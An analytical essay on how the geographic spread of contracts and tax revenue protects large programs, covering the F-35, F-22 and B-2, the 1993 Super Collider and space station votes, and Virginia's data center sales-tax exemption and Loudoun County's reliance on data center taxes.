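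Spinney's main example of political engineering was the B-2 bomber. In July 1989, as some members of Congress were organizing to cancel it, its manufacturer, Northrop, released previously classified figures showing work in 46 states and 383 of the 435 House districts. Opalo's *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States* quotes the journalist James Fallows, who wrote that the bomber's opponents "got nowhere" after that. Spreading the work this widely may have helped prevent outright cancellation, but the Air Force ended up with only 21 of the 132 B-2s it had planned to buy, partly because the Cold War ended.

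### Counting the F-35's suppliers and districts

The F-35 is the most expensive weapons program in history. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $12 Billion More to Bolster F-35 Jet Program* (2026) put the cost of developing and building it at $485 billion, with another $1.2 trillion to support 2,470 planes over decades of service. Responsible Statecraft's *F-35* contrasts a total of $2 trillion with the $200 billion that officials expected in 2001. Because that total includes decades of operation, $485 billion is the better comparison, and it is still more than double the 2001 estimate, without adjusting for inflation. The share of the time that the planes could perform at least one of their missions also fell, from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026).

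Critics often attribute the program's survival to the location of its suppliers. In a 2013 article excerpted by the blog The Dish, the journalist Adam Ciralsky wrote that the program's designers had placed subcontracts in key districts to make it immune to cancellation. General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the program at the time, called this "quite frankly a brilliant strategy", though he may also have been referring to the foreign countries that had joined as partners.

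Published counts of the districts involved range from about 90 to 307, and neither comes with an explanation of how it was made. The lower count is from the caption of a map, posted by Opalo in January 2015, that shows where F-35 parts come from in "more than 90 Congressional districts". It appears to count the districts marked on the map, which may not cover every supplier. The higher count appears in *F-35 Program Exceeds $2 Trillion* (2026), an online summary by Predictive History Analysis that mentions 1,400 subcontractors in 307 districts and 45 states. The summary credits Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favors military restraint, but the magazine's article on the $2 trillion cost has no district count. Ciralsky also gave 1,400 subcontractors, so the 307 figure may be more than a decade old.

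Lockheed Martin publishes figures for suppliers, states and jobs, but its *Economic Impact* page gives two supplier totals, 1,650 and 1,900. AeroDynamic Advisory, a consultancy that assessed the company's economic claims, counted more than 1,700 worldwide. The totals may differ because of their dates or because only some include foreign firms. In late 2016, The Fiscal Times reported more than 1,250.

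| Source | Suppliers | States | House districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciralsky, in The Dish (2013) | about 1,400 | 46 | no number |
| Opalo (2015) | no number | no number | more than 90 |
| The Fiscal Times (2016) | more than 1,250 | 45 | no number |
| Predictive History Analysis (2026) | 1,400 | 45 | 307 |
| Lockheed Martin (current page) | 1,650 or 1,900 | 49 and Puerto Rico | no number |

The 307 figure is plausible for a program with this many suppliers, but it is not established. Even an accurate figure would count a small machine shop the same as the final assembly plant in Fort Worth, Texas. In one of the *FY27 F-35 Governor Support Letters*, the governor of Texas credited the program with 49,000 direct and indirect jobs in the state. That is about 17 percent of the 290,000 jobs Lockheed claims nationwide, though Texas has fewer than 9 percent of House seats. New Hampshire has the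 most jobs relative to population, but still only about 319 per 100,000 residents, according to Axios' *These states have the most F-35 fighter jet jobs* (2025).

The job figures are also uncertain. *Promising the Sky* (Hartung, 2014) disputed Lockheed's claim at the time that the F-35 supported 125,000 jobs, and the National Taxpayers Union's *New Report Raises Doubts About F-35 Jobs Claims* gives Hartung's estimate as 50,000 to 60,000. A company defending a program has a reason to count the jobs that depend on it as broadly as possible.

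The program's supporters use these numbers. Breaking Defense reported that the machinists' union warned Democratic leaders of the political risk of cutting F-35 jobs in states such as Texas and Georgia, where the party hoped to win or keep seats. Rutherford (2026) defended the aircraft in *The F-35 Lightning II is more than a plane*, partly by citing its value to the economy of the Florida district he represents. These examples show that legislators hear the argument, but not how many of them would otherwise vote to cancel the program.

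The F-35 program's political support has not protected every order. In 2025 the Air Force asked Congress for 24 planes instead of the 48 it had forecast a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Slashes in Half Its Request for Air Force F-35s* (2025). In 2024 the House voted to authorize 58 planes across the services, ten fewer than the Pentagon wanted. But it kept the savings of about $1 billion in the program, directing the money to production problems that were delaying the plane's upgrade, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Political Footprint of the Military Industry* (2024).

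### How the F-22 lost its funding

By 2009 the Pentagon had decided to stop at 187 F-22s. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate Armed Services Committee still added $1.75 billion to the annual defense bill for seven more, in a vote that its chairman, Carl Levin, called very close. Companies in 44 states made the plane or its parts, according to PBS's *Senate Vote Against F-22 Funds a Win for Obama*. Levin, a Democrat, and John McCain, the committee's senior Republican, offered an amendment to remove the money. It passed 58 to 40 on July 21.

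The six states without F-22 work have only 12 senators, so at least 46 of the amendment's 58 votes came from the 44 states with it. Most of those 46 senators may have had too little of that work in their states to care. By the logic of the 218-district example, senators would defend the program only if their state's share of the work outweighed its share of the cost.

The vote crossed party lines. The Nation's *Senate Rejects F-22 Boondoggle* reported that 42 Democrats, 15 Republicans and one independent voted in favor. The Washington Times (2009) reported that President Obama faced powerful Democratic committee chairmen and members of both parties whose states helped build the plane.

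Several things helped the amendment. The Pentagon, which was buying the plane, wanted to stop. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it was time to close the production line, and Levin read their letter to the Senate. Obama promised to veto the whole bill if it included the money, so the plane's supporters would have needed two thirds of both chambers to override him. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Significance of the F-22 Vote* (2009) described an organized effort by Levin and the Pentagon to count votes, persuade undecided senators and win over some who had initially supported the plane.

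The amendment also restored money that the committee had cut from other parts of the defense bill to pay for the seven planes. According to the Congressional Record (2009), it returned $850 million to operations and maintenance, $400 million to military personnel and $500 million across the department. Voting against the F-22 therefore meant voting for programs that had their own constituents. The savings went to particular parts of the military, whose leaders could ask senators for them, whereas in the simple model of distributive politics they go back to taxpayers in amounts too small to notice.

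The F-35 also softened the loss of the F-22 for Lockheed, the main contractor for both planes. The same bill paid for 30 F-35s, and Gates planned to buy roughly 500 over the next five years, so the order Lockheed lost was much smaller than the one it kept. Suppliers that worked only on the F-22 had no F-35 orders to make up for the loss. NDU Press (2019) contrasted the F-22, built for the Air Force alone, with the F-35, which has versions for three services. A plane that several services want has more defenders inside the Pentagon, regardless of where its parts are made.

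A single vote is not enough to separate the effects of these factors, but an earlier attempt to end production helps narrow them down. Levin told the Senate that President George W. Bush had also tried to stop the F-22, at 183 planes. The Pentagon's judgment and the wide spread of suppliers were much the same then, so neither explains why the effort succeeded in 2009. The veto threat, the lobbying campaign and the progress of the F-35 are more likely explanations.

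The House had approved money for more F-22s, but the final bill, which Obama signed that October, left the money out. The last plane left the factory in December 2011. The Air Force kept flying the F-22s it had, which preserved work for the bases and companies that maintained them. The closest equivalent for AI infrastructure would be to stop building new data centers. Closing those already running would also threaten the people who operate and supply them, whose F-22 counterparts were largely unaffected.

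### Whether local contracts change votes

Famous programs are a poor sample because writers choose them for having survived or because they were unexpectedly canceled. Researchers have tried to test the effect of local contracts more systematically with roll calls, the recorded votes of individual members. They estimate a member's ideology from other votes, then check whether contracts in the member's district help predict votes on weapons. The political scientist James Lindsay took this approach to strategic weapons, such as nuclear missiles, and found that ideology mattered more than local contracts. In the introduction to *The American Warfare State*, Rebecca Thorpe contrasts such quantitative work with the many case studies of legislators fighting for weapons built in their districts.

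Thorpe argues that the size of a contract matters less than how much the local economy depends on it. A $50 million contract might barely affect the economy of Los Angeles but support the largest employer in a rural county. She found that legislators from places that depend heavily on defense work are more likely to support military spending. A study that counts only dollars could miss this pattern, because the largest contracts often go to large cities with many other employers. However, dependence is harder to measure than dollars, and people in a town that has relied on defense work for decades may also view the military more favorably for other reasons.

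A legislator's ideology also partly reflects local interests. A district full of shipyards and air bases may tend to elect people who support a large military, and their later votes will look ideological. Adjusting for ideology then removes part of the contracts' effect on votes. Researchers can also overestimate that effect, since a company may be more welcome in a district that already supports the military. A simple correlation between contracts and votes would attribute this existing support to the contracts.

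Roll-call votes also leave out decisions that members make elsewhere. Taxpayers for Common Sense counted 1,072 increases that lawmakers secured in the weapons and research accounts for fiscal 2024, worth more than $21 billion. The average was about $20 million, small enough that few members would demand a separate vote. Over 72 percent of the increases lawmakers proposed for fiscal 2025 were for projects for which the Pentagon had requested no money. Even the F-22 money was added to the bill in committee, and the full Senate took up the issue only because the chairman opposed it.

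If local spending does win support, a contractor still has to decide how many districts to spread it across. In the passage that Opalo quotes, Fallows reasoned that one $10 million contract wins one representative, two $5 million contracts are twice as good, and three worth $3 million each are better still. But Kasdin and Lin (2019), in *Contracts, Agency Vulnerability, and the Allocation of Federal Funds*, start from the premise that legislators can claim credit only for awards large enough for people to notice. If so, a $300,000 order for brackets may not win the vote of the representative whose district receives it.

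### Where subcontract money goes

Many studies of defense spending use records of prime contracts, which the Pentagon signs directly with a company. These records usually assign the whole contract to the place where the main contractor does its work. The working paper *Subcontracting in Federal Spending* (Park, Zhou and Zubairy, 2025, revised 2026) uses newer federal data on the companies those contractors hire. It finds that more than 70 percent of subcontract dollars cross state lines and about 90 percent cross county lines.

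For example, Boeing received an $88.1 million contract for aircraft components in 2016. Prime-contract data assign all of it to St. Louis, but Boeing subcontracted $21.9 million, about a quarter, to other companies. PPG Industries in Huntsville, Alabama, received $6.0 million, and three firms in Kansas received a total of $1.7 million. A study based on prime contracts would miss the stake that the representatives of those places had in the contract. It would also overstate the stake of the representative for Boeing's plant by a third, because only $66.2 million stayed with the company.

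Errors of this kind tend to hide a relationship between money and votes. In the simplest case, where the errors are random and account for half the variation in measured spending, a study will find about half the true effect. Subcontracting errors are not random, because measured spending is always too high in the main contractor's district and too low in the subcontractors' districts, but they still make it harder to distinguish members with a stake from members without one.

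The size of the problem depends on how much work contractors subcontract. If they subcontract a quarter of the money and 70 percent of that crosses state lines, about 17 percent of the original contract ends up in another state. Correcting for subcontracts raised Park and colleagues' estimates of how much prime contracts stimulate a local economy, but only by 10 to 20 percent, so better data alone probably would not overturn Lindsay's finding. The correction matters more for a program like the F-35, whose political reputation depends on small suppliers far from the main factory. Federal reporting rules also cover only firms that the main contractor hires directly, so the data omit purchases further down the supply chain.

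Counting subcontracts may also overstate the political support they create. Park and colleagues found that subcontracts add fewer jobs per dollar than prime contracts, and that those jobs don't last as long. This is partly because the money goes mainly to large manufacturers, whose employment changes less when they get a new order. Subcontracting relationships are also less stable, which gives firms less reason to hire. A company with a short-term order for one of an aircraft's many components has little reason to lobby for the whole aircraft, although a large supplier with orders from several programs may lobby for all of them.

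Data centers also depend on distant suppliers for transformers, cooling equipment and chips, so a map of data centers leaves out some of the districts that profit from building them. Most of these suppliers earn their money during construction and when owners replace equipment. They would have a strong reason to oppose a halt to new projects but much less reason to defend a single existing data center.

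### Spread without political intent

Some people who know the process well say contractors consider votes when they place work. Thomas Christie, a former senior Pentagon acquisitions official, said that an "upfront question with any program now" is how many congressional districts it is in, according to a *Foreign Policy* article excerpted in Slashdot's *The Pentagon's $399 Billion Plane to Nowhere*. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in *Spare Us the F-35 Parts Mismanagement*, claiming that the F-35's architects deliberately scattered subcontracts across 45 states. Such testimony is worth taking seriously, but a count of states or districts adds little to it, because a large program would reach many of them anyway.

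Chance alone would spread it widely. If each of 1,400 suppliers were equally likely to be in any of the 435 House districts, the expected number of districts with at least one supplier would be

*435 × [1 − (434/435)¹⁴⁰⁰] ≈ 418*

The figure of 307 is well below that. If it is accurate, F-35 suppliers are more clustered than they would be if placed at random, as one would expect of an industry concentrated around certain cities. Lockheed could still have chosen some suppliers because of who represents their districts. To detect that, a researcher would have to compare the chosen suppliers with other companies that could have done the work, including on price and quality.

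Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf (2017), in *The Arsenal of Democracy*, made this kind of comparison for the Second World War. The federal government spent $196 billion on military supplies between June 1940 and June 1945. The researchers compared the contracts each state received with its prewar factories and its estimated likelihood of deciding the 1944 presidential election. Manufacturing capacity alone explained more than 60 percent of the variation in contracts among states. Electoral importance was at best a weak predictor, and contracts did not shift toward decisive states as the election approached. States with members on the main military and spending committees did not receive more either.

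New factories would have been easier to place for political reasons than supply contracts, which generally needed existing plants, but Rhode and colleagues found no sign of political targeting in the factories' locations either. Wartime work still spread across most of the country. Car factories made about a fifth of American munitions, and the car industry had plants in 44 of the 48 states. The F-22 program later reached 44 states too, but an industry's ordinary geography can produce that count.

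The war was an unusual test because business executives ran the agencies that placed the contracts, and choosing a bad factory could lead to defeat. A peacetime program is less urgent and may leave more room for favors. The study examined how officials distributed money, not whether Congress would later protect the places that received it.

Federal rules also help spread weapons work across districts. Park and colleagues note that the government requires many large contractors to plan for giving some of their work to small and disadvantaged businesses. A contractor following those rules will add suppliers, and often districts, even if it has no political aim. Congress may have written the rules with local voters in mind, but that would be a general policy rather than a plan to protect one weapon.

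Even Northrop's release of the B-2 figures does not prove that the company chose its suppliers to influence Congress. The release shows that Northrop thought 383 districts would impress Congress in 1989, but it had chosen suppliers years earlier, when the program was secret and few of the members it might have hoped to influence could have known that their districts were involved.

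## The Super Collider and the space station in 1993

In June 1993 the House voted on whether to end the country's two largest science projects. Space Station Freedom was a crewed orbital laboratory that NASA was developing with Europe, Japan and Canada. The Superconducting Super Collider was to be a ring-shaped tunnel in Texas, about 53 miles around, where physicists would smash protons together to learn why particles have mass. On June 23 the House kept the station by 216 votes to 215. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the collider, and Congress canceled the project that October.

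The Super Collider and the space station both had contractors in most states, both cost far more than their sponsors had promised, and the same members of Congress voted on both. Soon after Congress cancelled the collider, the American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993) listed several possible reasons why only the station had survived. One was that the number and distribution of the jobs the station supported were "far greater".

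### How the collider lost the House

The historian Daniel Kevles writes in *Good-bye to the SSC* that more than half the states took steps to compete for the collider after the Energy Department opened the contest in April 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Texas Picked for Super Collider* reported that the winner could expect thousands of construction jobs, as many as 3,000 permanent jobs and an annual budget of $270 million. On November 10, 1988, two days after George H. W. Bush of Texas won the presidency, the department chose a site south of Dallas. Senators from Illinois and Michigan, two of the losing finalists, blamed politics, although a National Academy of Sciences committee had rated the site outstanding on every major criterion and Texas had offered $1 billion of its own money.

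The collider still had broad support in the House after Texas was chosen as the site. In June 1989, seven months after the choice, Representative Dennis Eckart of Ohio proposed to remove all the construction money, and the House rejected his amendment by 330 votes to 93 (Voteview, *101st Congress > House > Vote 108*; excerpts from the debate are in The Scientist's *SSC Debate*). If most members had backed the collider only in the hope of hosting it, Eckart should have won many more votes. Losing the site may still have weakened support later, since the other states may have hoped for contracts in 1989 and then had little reason to keep paying as the price rose.

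The collider's estimated cost was $4.4 billion when Texas won the site, $5.9 billion when Congress approved construction, and $8.2 billion after physicists improved the design. In 1990 Congress capped domestic spending, so more money for the collider meant less for other domestic programs. The House first voted to end the project in June 1992, but the Senate saved it. President Clinton then proposed extending construction by three years, which would have lowered the annual cost but raised the total to almost $11 billion.

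The table lists the number of votes to keep each project, followed by the number to end it. AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) gives the 1992 House votes, and AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993) gives the 1992 Senate votes. The station's 1993 Senate vote comes from Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 272*.

| | Collider | Station |
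|---|---|---|
| House, 1992 | 181–232 | 237–181 |
| Senate, 1992 | 62–32 | 63–34 |
| House, June 23 and 24, 1993 | 150–280 | 216–215 |
| House, June 28, 1993 | no vote | 220–196 |
| Senate, September 1993 | 57–42 | 59–40 |
| House, October 1993 | 143–282 | no vote |

The Senate results count against the idea that the location of jobs decided the matter. Every state has two senators, so a project with work in many states should do especially well there, yet the station did hardly any better than the collider in either year. One reason may be the support of J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote the collider's budget. Kevles reports that Johnston had opposed the project but became a strong ally after General Dynamics committed to making magnets for it at a large factory in Louisiana. Johnston had also become enthusiastic about the physics.

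Both chambers have to pass a spending bill, so a Senate majority could not save the collider without the House. In 1992 the House had accepted a final bill that restored the money. In 1993 the negotiators again restored the full amount, but on October 19 the House returned the bill with instructions to end the project. The collider needed new money every year, so one chamber could stop it. Under the base-closure procedure, by contrast, both chambers had to act to prevent a closure. A privately financed data center needs no annual vote in Congress, so the collider is a better precedent for computing sites that the federal government pays for.

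By then the government had spent about $2 billion and the collider was about one-fifth complete, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HOUSE OF REPRESENTATIVES*. Congress provided another $640 million to shut it down. Under the terms in AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993), full-time contractor employees who lost their jobs could receive up to 90 days' pay.

### Many contracts and many jobs

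Supporters of the collider could point to about 20,000 contracts with businesses in most states. By 1991, scientists and engineers at 90 universities and institutes in about 30 states had also received more than $100 million for research, an average of a little over $1 million per institution. But most of the money was in procurement contracts, and Kevles found that the vast majority of these had gone to Texas, California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, with Texas receiving by far the largest share.

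The station's backers pointed to the jobs it provided, but estimates of the number varied widely. In the June 23 debate, printed in the Congressional Record (1993), James Traficant of Ohio cited 75,000 jobs in 40 states, and Norman Mineta of California cited 70,000 direct and indirect jobs. Ronald Machtley of Rhode Island cited a newspaper's figure of 17,000 people working on the project. The larger totals probably include jobs at suppliers and at businesses where the station's workers spent their wages. Estimates for California also varied. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Space Station Vote by House a Boon to Aerospace Firms* reported that ending the station would eliminate 15,000 aerospace jobs in Southern California. Esteban Torres, a California Democrat, told the House in 1993 that the project employed 4,261 people statewide.

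David Obey of Wisconsin accused NASA of "salting contracts in hundreds of congressional districts", much as critics accuse weapons makers of political engineering. But small amounts of station work did not necessarily win votes. Charles Schumer of New York told the House that, by NASA's own figures, the station provided 153 jobs in his state, which he called a good reason to oppose it (AIP, *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations*, 1993). New York had 31 districts, so that was an average of about five jobs per district.

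How each state's members voted gives a better idea of which jobs mattered. AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) lists the members who backed the collider on June 24. AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Space Station Appropriations* (1993) lists those who opposed the station or did not vote on June 28, when the House decided on its actual funding. Counting the names by state gives these results:

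| State | House seats | Votes for the collider | Votes for the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Alabama | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Florida | 23 | 10 | 21 |
| California | 52 | 18 | 34 |
| New York | 31 | 6 | 9 |
| Illinois | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Massachusetts | 10 | 1 | 2 |

Texas, which had the collider, supported it almost unanimously. The other four states that received most of the procurement money gave it 30 of their 113 votes, or 27 percent, slightly less than the 30 percent it received from the remaining 45 states. The money did not produce a bloc of defenders in those four states, possibly because their share was small next to that of Texas or too scattered for anyone to notice.

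The station had several such blocs. NASA had major centers in Texas, Alabama and Florida, and two of the three main contractors were in Southern California. The station got 70 more House votes than the collider, and Florida and California accounted for 27 of that difference. The remaining 43 came from other states, and the available job figures are too rough to show how many of the districts behind those votes had much station work.

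Comparing states within a single vote rules out some explanations that comparing the two projects cannot. Each project's cost, management and scientific value were the same for every member who voted on it, so they cannot explain why Florida supported the station and New York did not. Party and ideology can explain some of the difference, because the two states elected different kinds of representatives. Motives are also hard to infer from votes. All seven of Alabama's members voted for the collider, although the state was not among the main recipients of collider money. They may have been returning a favor to Texans who supported the station, or they may have liked both projects.

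Having many station workers in a district did not guarantee its member's support. Anthony Beilenson of California told the Los Angeles Times (*House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote*) that many lived in his district, but he voted to end the project because he did not think it was a wise use of taxes. Timothy Penny of Minnesota, who had some station jobs in his district, also spoke in favor of ending it.

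Silvex, a metal-plating company with 80 employees in Westbrook, Maine, was at the other extreme. The Portland Press Herald (1993) reported that it was close to winning a $65 million collider contract when Congress canceled the project. Yet neither of Maine's representatives had voted for the collider in June, and George Mitchell of Maine, the Senate majority leader, had announced that he would oppose both the collider and the space station. Because Silvex had not yet won the work, nobody in Westbrook stood to lose an existing job.

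### Explanations other than jobs

Nearly a hundred members voted on June 24 to end the collider and four days later to fund the station. They included Sherwood Boehlert of New York and Jim Slattery of Kansas, who led the campaign against the collider. Tim Roemer of Indiana, who led the campaign against the station, voted to keep the collider and end the station. These members evidently saw a difference between the projects, though not necessarily in jobs.

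Rising cost alone is unlikely to explain why Congress cancelled the collider but kept the station. The collider's price had grown to about two and a half times the 1988 estimate, while the station's had more than quadrupled, from $8 billion in 1984 to more than $35 billion before the latest redesign. However, the most recent plans moved their costs in opposite directions. Clinton had just chosen a smaller station, with a five-year budget of $10.5 billion instead of $14.4 billion, while his plan for the collider raised its total cost.

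Scientists also objected to both projects. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids and liquids, had testified that his field gave society more for each dollar than particle physics did. Other prominent physicists thought the collider was good science but too expensive. The scientific case for the station was, if anything, weaker. President Bush's science adviser had written in 1991 that its experiments in near-weightlessness did not come close to justifying the cost, and the station's opponents listed the American Physical Society on their side.

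The new members elected in 1992 do not explain why the collider did so much worse than the station. There were more than a hundred of them, and many had promised to cut spending. AIP counted 81 of 113 freshmen against the collider, but Kevles notes that returning members also opposed it, by 200 to 111. If the freshmen had split in the same proportion, the collider would have gained only about eight votes. The House had also voted to end the collider in 1992, before they arrived. The freshmen could easily have changed the result of the station's first vote, however, because it was decided by a single vote.

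The projects differed more clearly in their foreign funding. The collider's budget assumed $1.7 billion from abroad, but by 1992 the only pledge was $50 million in goods and services from India. The station's partners had committed about $8 billion and already spent at least $3 billion, under agreements they regarded as treaties. Members of Congress could therefore argue that ending the station would break a promise to allies. The collider's shortage of foreign money may have been a result of its trouble in Congress as well as a cause. According to a Senate committee report quoted by AIP, the yearly fights over the project made foreign governments reluctant to commit money.

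Poor management hurt both projects, but NASA had a more convincing plan to correct it. The Energy Department struggled to explain to House critics why the collider lacked a system for tracking its spending accurately. Louis Stokes of Ohio, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the station, made his support conditional on immediate management changes. The station's redesign already included some of these changes, such as a single prime contractor.

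The White House also worked harder for the station than for the collider. Clinton's *Letter to Representative William H. Natcher on the Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) restated his support for the collider a week before the votes. For the station, Vice President Al Gore went to the Capitol to lobby members, and NASA's administrator made more than 100 calls in 36 hours.

Kevles puts more weight on the end of the Cold War. Physicists had long received money partly because Congress connected their work with national security, and by 1993 the collider had neither that justification nor enough local support to replace it. The station had also lost its Cold War rival, but its supporters presented it as work for engineers whose defense jobs were disappearing. The two kinds of explanation are connected here, since the station's jobs mattered more to Congress when it was already worried about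 aerospace workers.

The two projects differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference saved the station. The station survived by one vote, so the jobs, the foreign partners and Gore's visit could each have been decisive. The collider was much further from survival, since at least 65 members would have had to change sides on June 24. Its defeat does show that contracts in most states are not always enough to protect a project.

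The House vote of June 1994 is another reason to doubt that jobs explain everything. Members voted 278 to 155 to keep the station. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) attributed the result to intensive lobbying, the redesign, lower costs and a new agreement with Russia. The station had gained 58 votes in a year, even though the administration had told NASA to cut the project's civil service and support contractor workforce by 30 percent.

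## Virginia's data centers and the 2026 fight over their tax exemption

Unlike the Super Collider, private data centers do not depend on Congress for money. The governments with the most reason to protect them are the counties that tax them and the states that compete for them. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and Inside Climate News' *Virginia Democrats Fail to Reach Compromise on Data Center Tax Exemption* cites a count of 575. Data centers employ few people once construction ends. Even so, when the state senate tried to end the industry's largest tax break in 2026, the dispute came within about a week of shutting down the state government, and the tax break survived.

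### A tax break with no ceiling

Since 2010, Virginia has exempted large data centers from sales tax on computer equipment and software. The tax ranges from 5.3 to 7 percent, depending on the locality. Under the conditions described in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026), a company generally has to invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the prevailing average wage. It also has to sign an agreement with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state agency that recruits businesses. The thresholds are lower in some distressed areas. The exemption also covers cooling equipment, backup generators and replacement servers, so a company benefits again each time it replaces its equipment, typically every three to five years.

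The exemption ends in June 2035 for most companies. A 2023 law extends it to 2040 for a company that invests at least $35 billion and creates 1,000 jobs, and to 2050 for one that invests at least $100 billion and creates 2,500 jobs. The law codified a deal Governor Glenn Youngkin had made with Amazon Web Services, according to SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers*. The final version passed the senate 36 to 4.

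The exemption has no ceiling, so its cost rises as companies spend more. The Commonwealth Institute, a policy group critical of the exemption, notes that legislators first expected it to reduce revenue by about $2.1 million a year. When they renewed it in 2016, they expected a cost of $56.6 million in fiscal 2021. In fiscal 2025, companies reported saving $1.94 billion on purchases of $33.2 billion, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). That is about $207,000 for each of the 9,395 jobs they reported.

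Accounts of the 2026 dispute put the exemption's annual cost at either $1.9 billion or $1.6 billion, the figure in Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). Probably only the larger figure includes local revenue. One percentage point of the sales tax goes to localities, so they would have received about $332 million from the tax on $33.2 billion in exempt purchases. Subtracting that from $1.94 billion leaves $1.61 billion. Both figures rest on company reports that the state did not check. State finance staff expect the exemption to cost only $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, so either their forecast is cautious or the companies' figure is high.

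### The state pays and the counties collect

The state gives up most of the sales tax, while counties and cities tax the buildings and the equipment inside them every year. The Economic Development Partnership estimated how much other tax revenue the investment and jobs of fiscal 2025 would bring in over five years. Comparing that estimate with the exemption's cost, split as above, gives a rough account of gains and losses for each level of government.

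| Fiscal 2025 investment | State | Localities |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax forgone (*F*) | $1.61 billion | $0.33 billion |
| Other taxes over five years (*T*) | $0.99 billion | $2.08 billion |
| Difference | loss of $0.62 billion | gain of $1.75 billion |
| Share of investment that must leave before repeal loses money | 62% | 14% |

The last row comes from a short calculation. With the exemption, a government collects *T*. If the legislature repeals the exemption and a share *x* of the investment goes to other states, the government collects both kinds of tax on what remains, or (1 − *x*)(*T* + *F*). Repeal therefore loses money when

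*x > F / (T + F)*

A county is worse off if repealing the exemption drives away one seventh of the data center investment, but the state still gains unless more than three fifths leaves. County officials can therefore oppose repeal over a risk that a state budget writer can reasonably accept.

Whether repeal would raise money for the state depends on how readily the industry would invest elsewhere, and the evidence is mixed. The legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption. If that still holds, repeal would cost the state money. The estimate best fits new projects, which a company could build in another state, and applies less to replacement servers for a building whose power and fiber the company would give up by moving. Louise Lucas, the Portsmouth Democrat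 who led the campaign for repeal, made a similar argument about the whole industry when she asked reporters where the companies would go, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Tax Exemption Changes Still Holding Up Virginia Budget*.

The auditors' later work is less favorable to the exemption. In 2024 they estimated that each dollar of forgone tax brought the state 48 cents in other revenue. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reported a new estimate of 22 cents for fiscal 2021 through 2025. At 22 cents, about 80 percent of the investment would have to leave before repeal cost the state money. Neither revenue estimate includes the property taxes that go to cities and counties. Cardinal News (2026) used the auditors' data to argue for the exemption, noting that it had produced more jobs per $1 million than any other state incentive except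 grants.

### How Loudoun County came to depend on data centers

Loudoun County, outside Washington, shows how large the entries in the table's local column can become. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reports that data centers supplied 38 percent of general fund revenue in the county's proposed budget for fiscal 2026. They occupy less than 3 percent of its land. For fiscal 2027, *FY 2027 Budget*, a presentation by the Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group, attributes 45 percent of local taxes and 69 percent of the growth in those taxes to data centers. The 38 and 45 percent figures do not show how much the county's dependence grew, because the general fund also includes revenue other than local taxes.

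The county used the money partly to lower other people's taxes. Its real estate tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026. According to Loudoun Possible's *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*, a presentation by the county's economic development office, the lower rate saves the owner of an average home about $3,531 a year. Rising home values would have allowed some of this reduction even without the data centers.

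Data centers probably pay the county roughly $1.2 billion a year in property taxes, more than the $1.1 billion it planned to spend on all its operations outside the schools in fiscal 2026. This estimate is based on the revenue stabilization fund that the county board created in 2023, with the goal of holding 10 percent of a year's property taxes from data centers. The fiscal 2026 budget proposed raising the fund from $80 million to $127.7 million, slightly above that goal.

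Replacing the whole $1.2 billion through the real estate tax could more than double the average homeowner's bill. Each cent on the tax rate raises $17.3 million, which implies taxable property worth $173 billion, including about $41 billion of data center property. If the data center property's value disappeared as well, a cent would raise only $13.2 million, and the county would need about 91 more cents. The rate would rise from $0.805 to about $1.71, and the average homeowner's bill from $6,280 to more than $13,000.

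A sudden loss of every data center is very unlikely, and the buildings would still keep some value. A one-tenth drop in data center tax revenue is more plausible. Replacing that revenue would require raising the tax rate by about 7 cents, which would add about $550 a year to the average homeowner's bill. The reserve could cover a drop of that size for one year, but would run out in about five weeks if all the revenue were lost.

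County officials already knew that this revenue was hard to predict. When they were considering the fund, Data Center Dynamics reported that the county had overestimated its revenue the year before because companies were slow to upgrade their equipment, mainly due to power grid problems. The next forecast was too low. Equipment loses value quickly, so the county needs companies to keep replacing it as well as stay open. At Loudoun's rate, every $100 million of assessed equipment brings in $4.15 million a year. The state's exemption makes each replacement cheaper, which supports the county's tax base at the state's expense.

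Loudoun Coalition wants Loudoun County to end its growing dependence on data center taxes. It proposes slowing spending growth, using "excess" data center revenue to avoid new debt, and no longer using that revenue to hold down homeowners' taxes. The fiscal 2027 budget partly fits that advice, since it puts more local tax money into construction projects. But it kept the real estate rate at $0.805, cut the vehicle tax rate, gave the schools the full $105 million increase they requested, and added 188 positions, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*.

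Decisions like these turn tax revenue into political protection for data centers. A teacher or car owner who dislikes data centers may still object if the county cuts pay or raises taxes after losing one. In Olson's theory, most taxpayers have too little at stake in any one program to organize, but an ordinary Loudoun household could lose hundreds or even thousands of dollars a year unless the state or someone else replaced the county's lost revenue.

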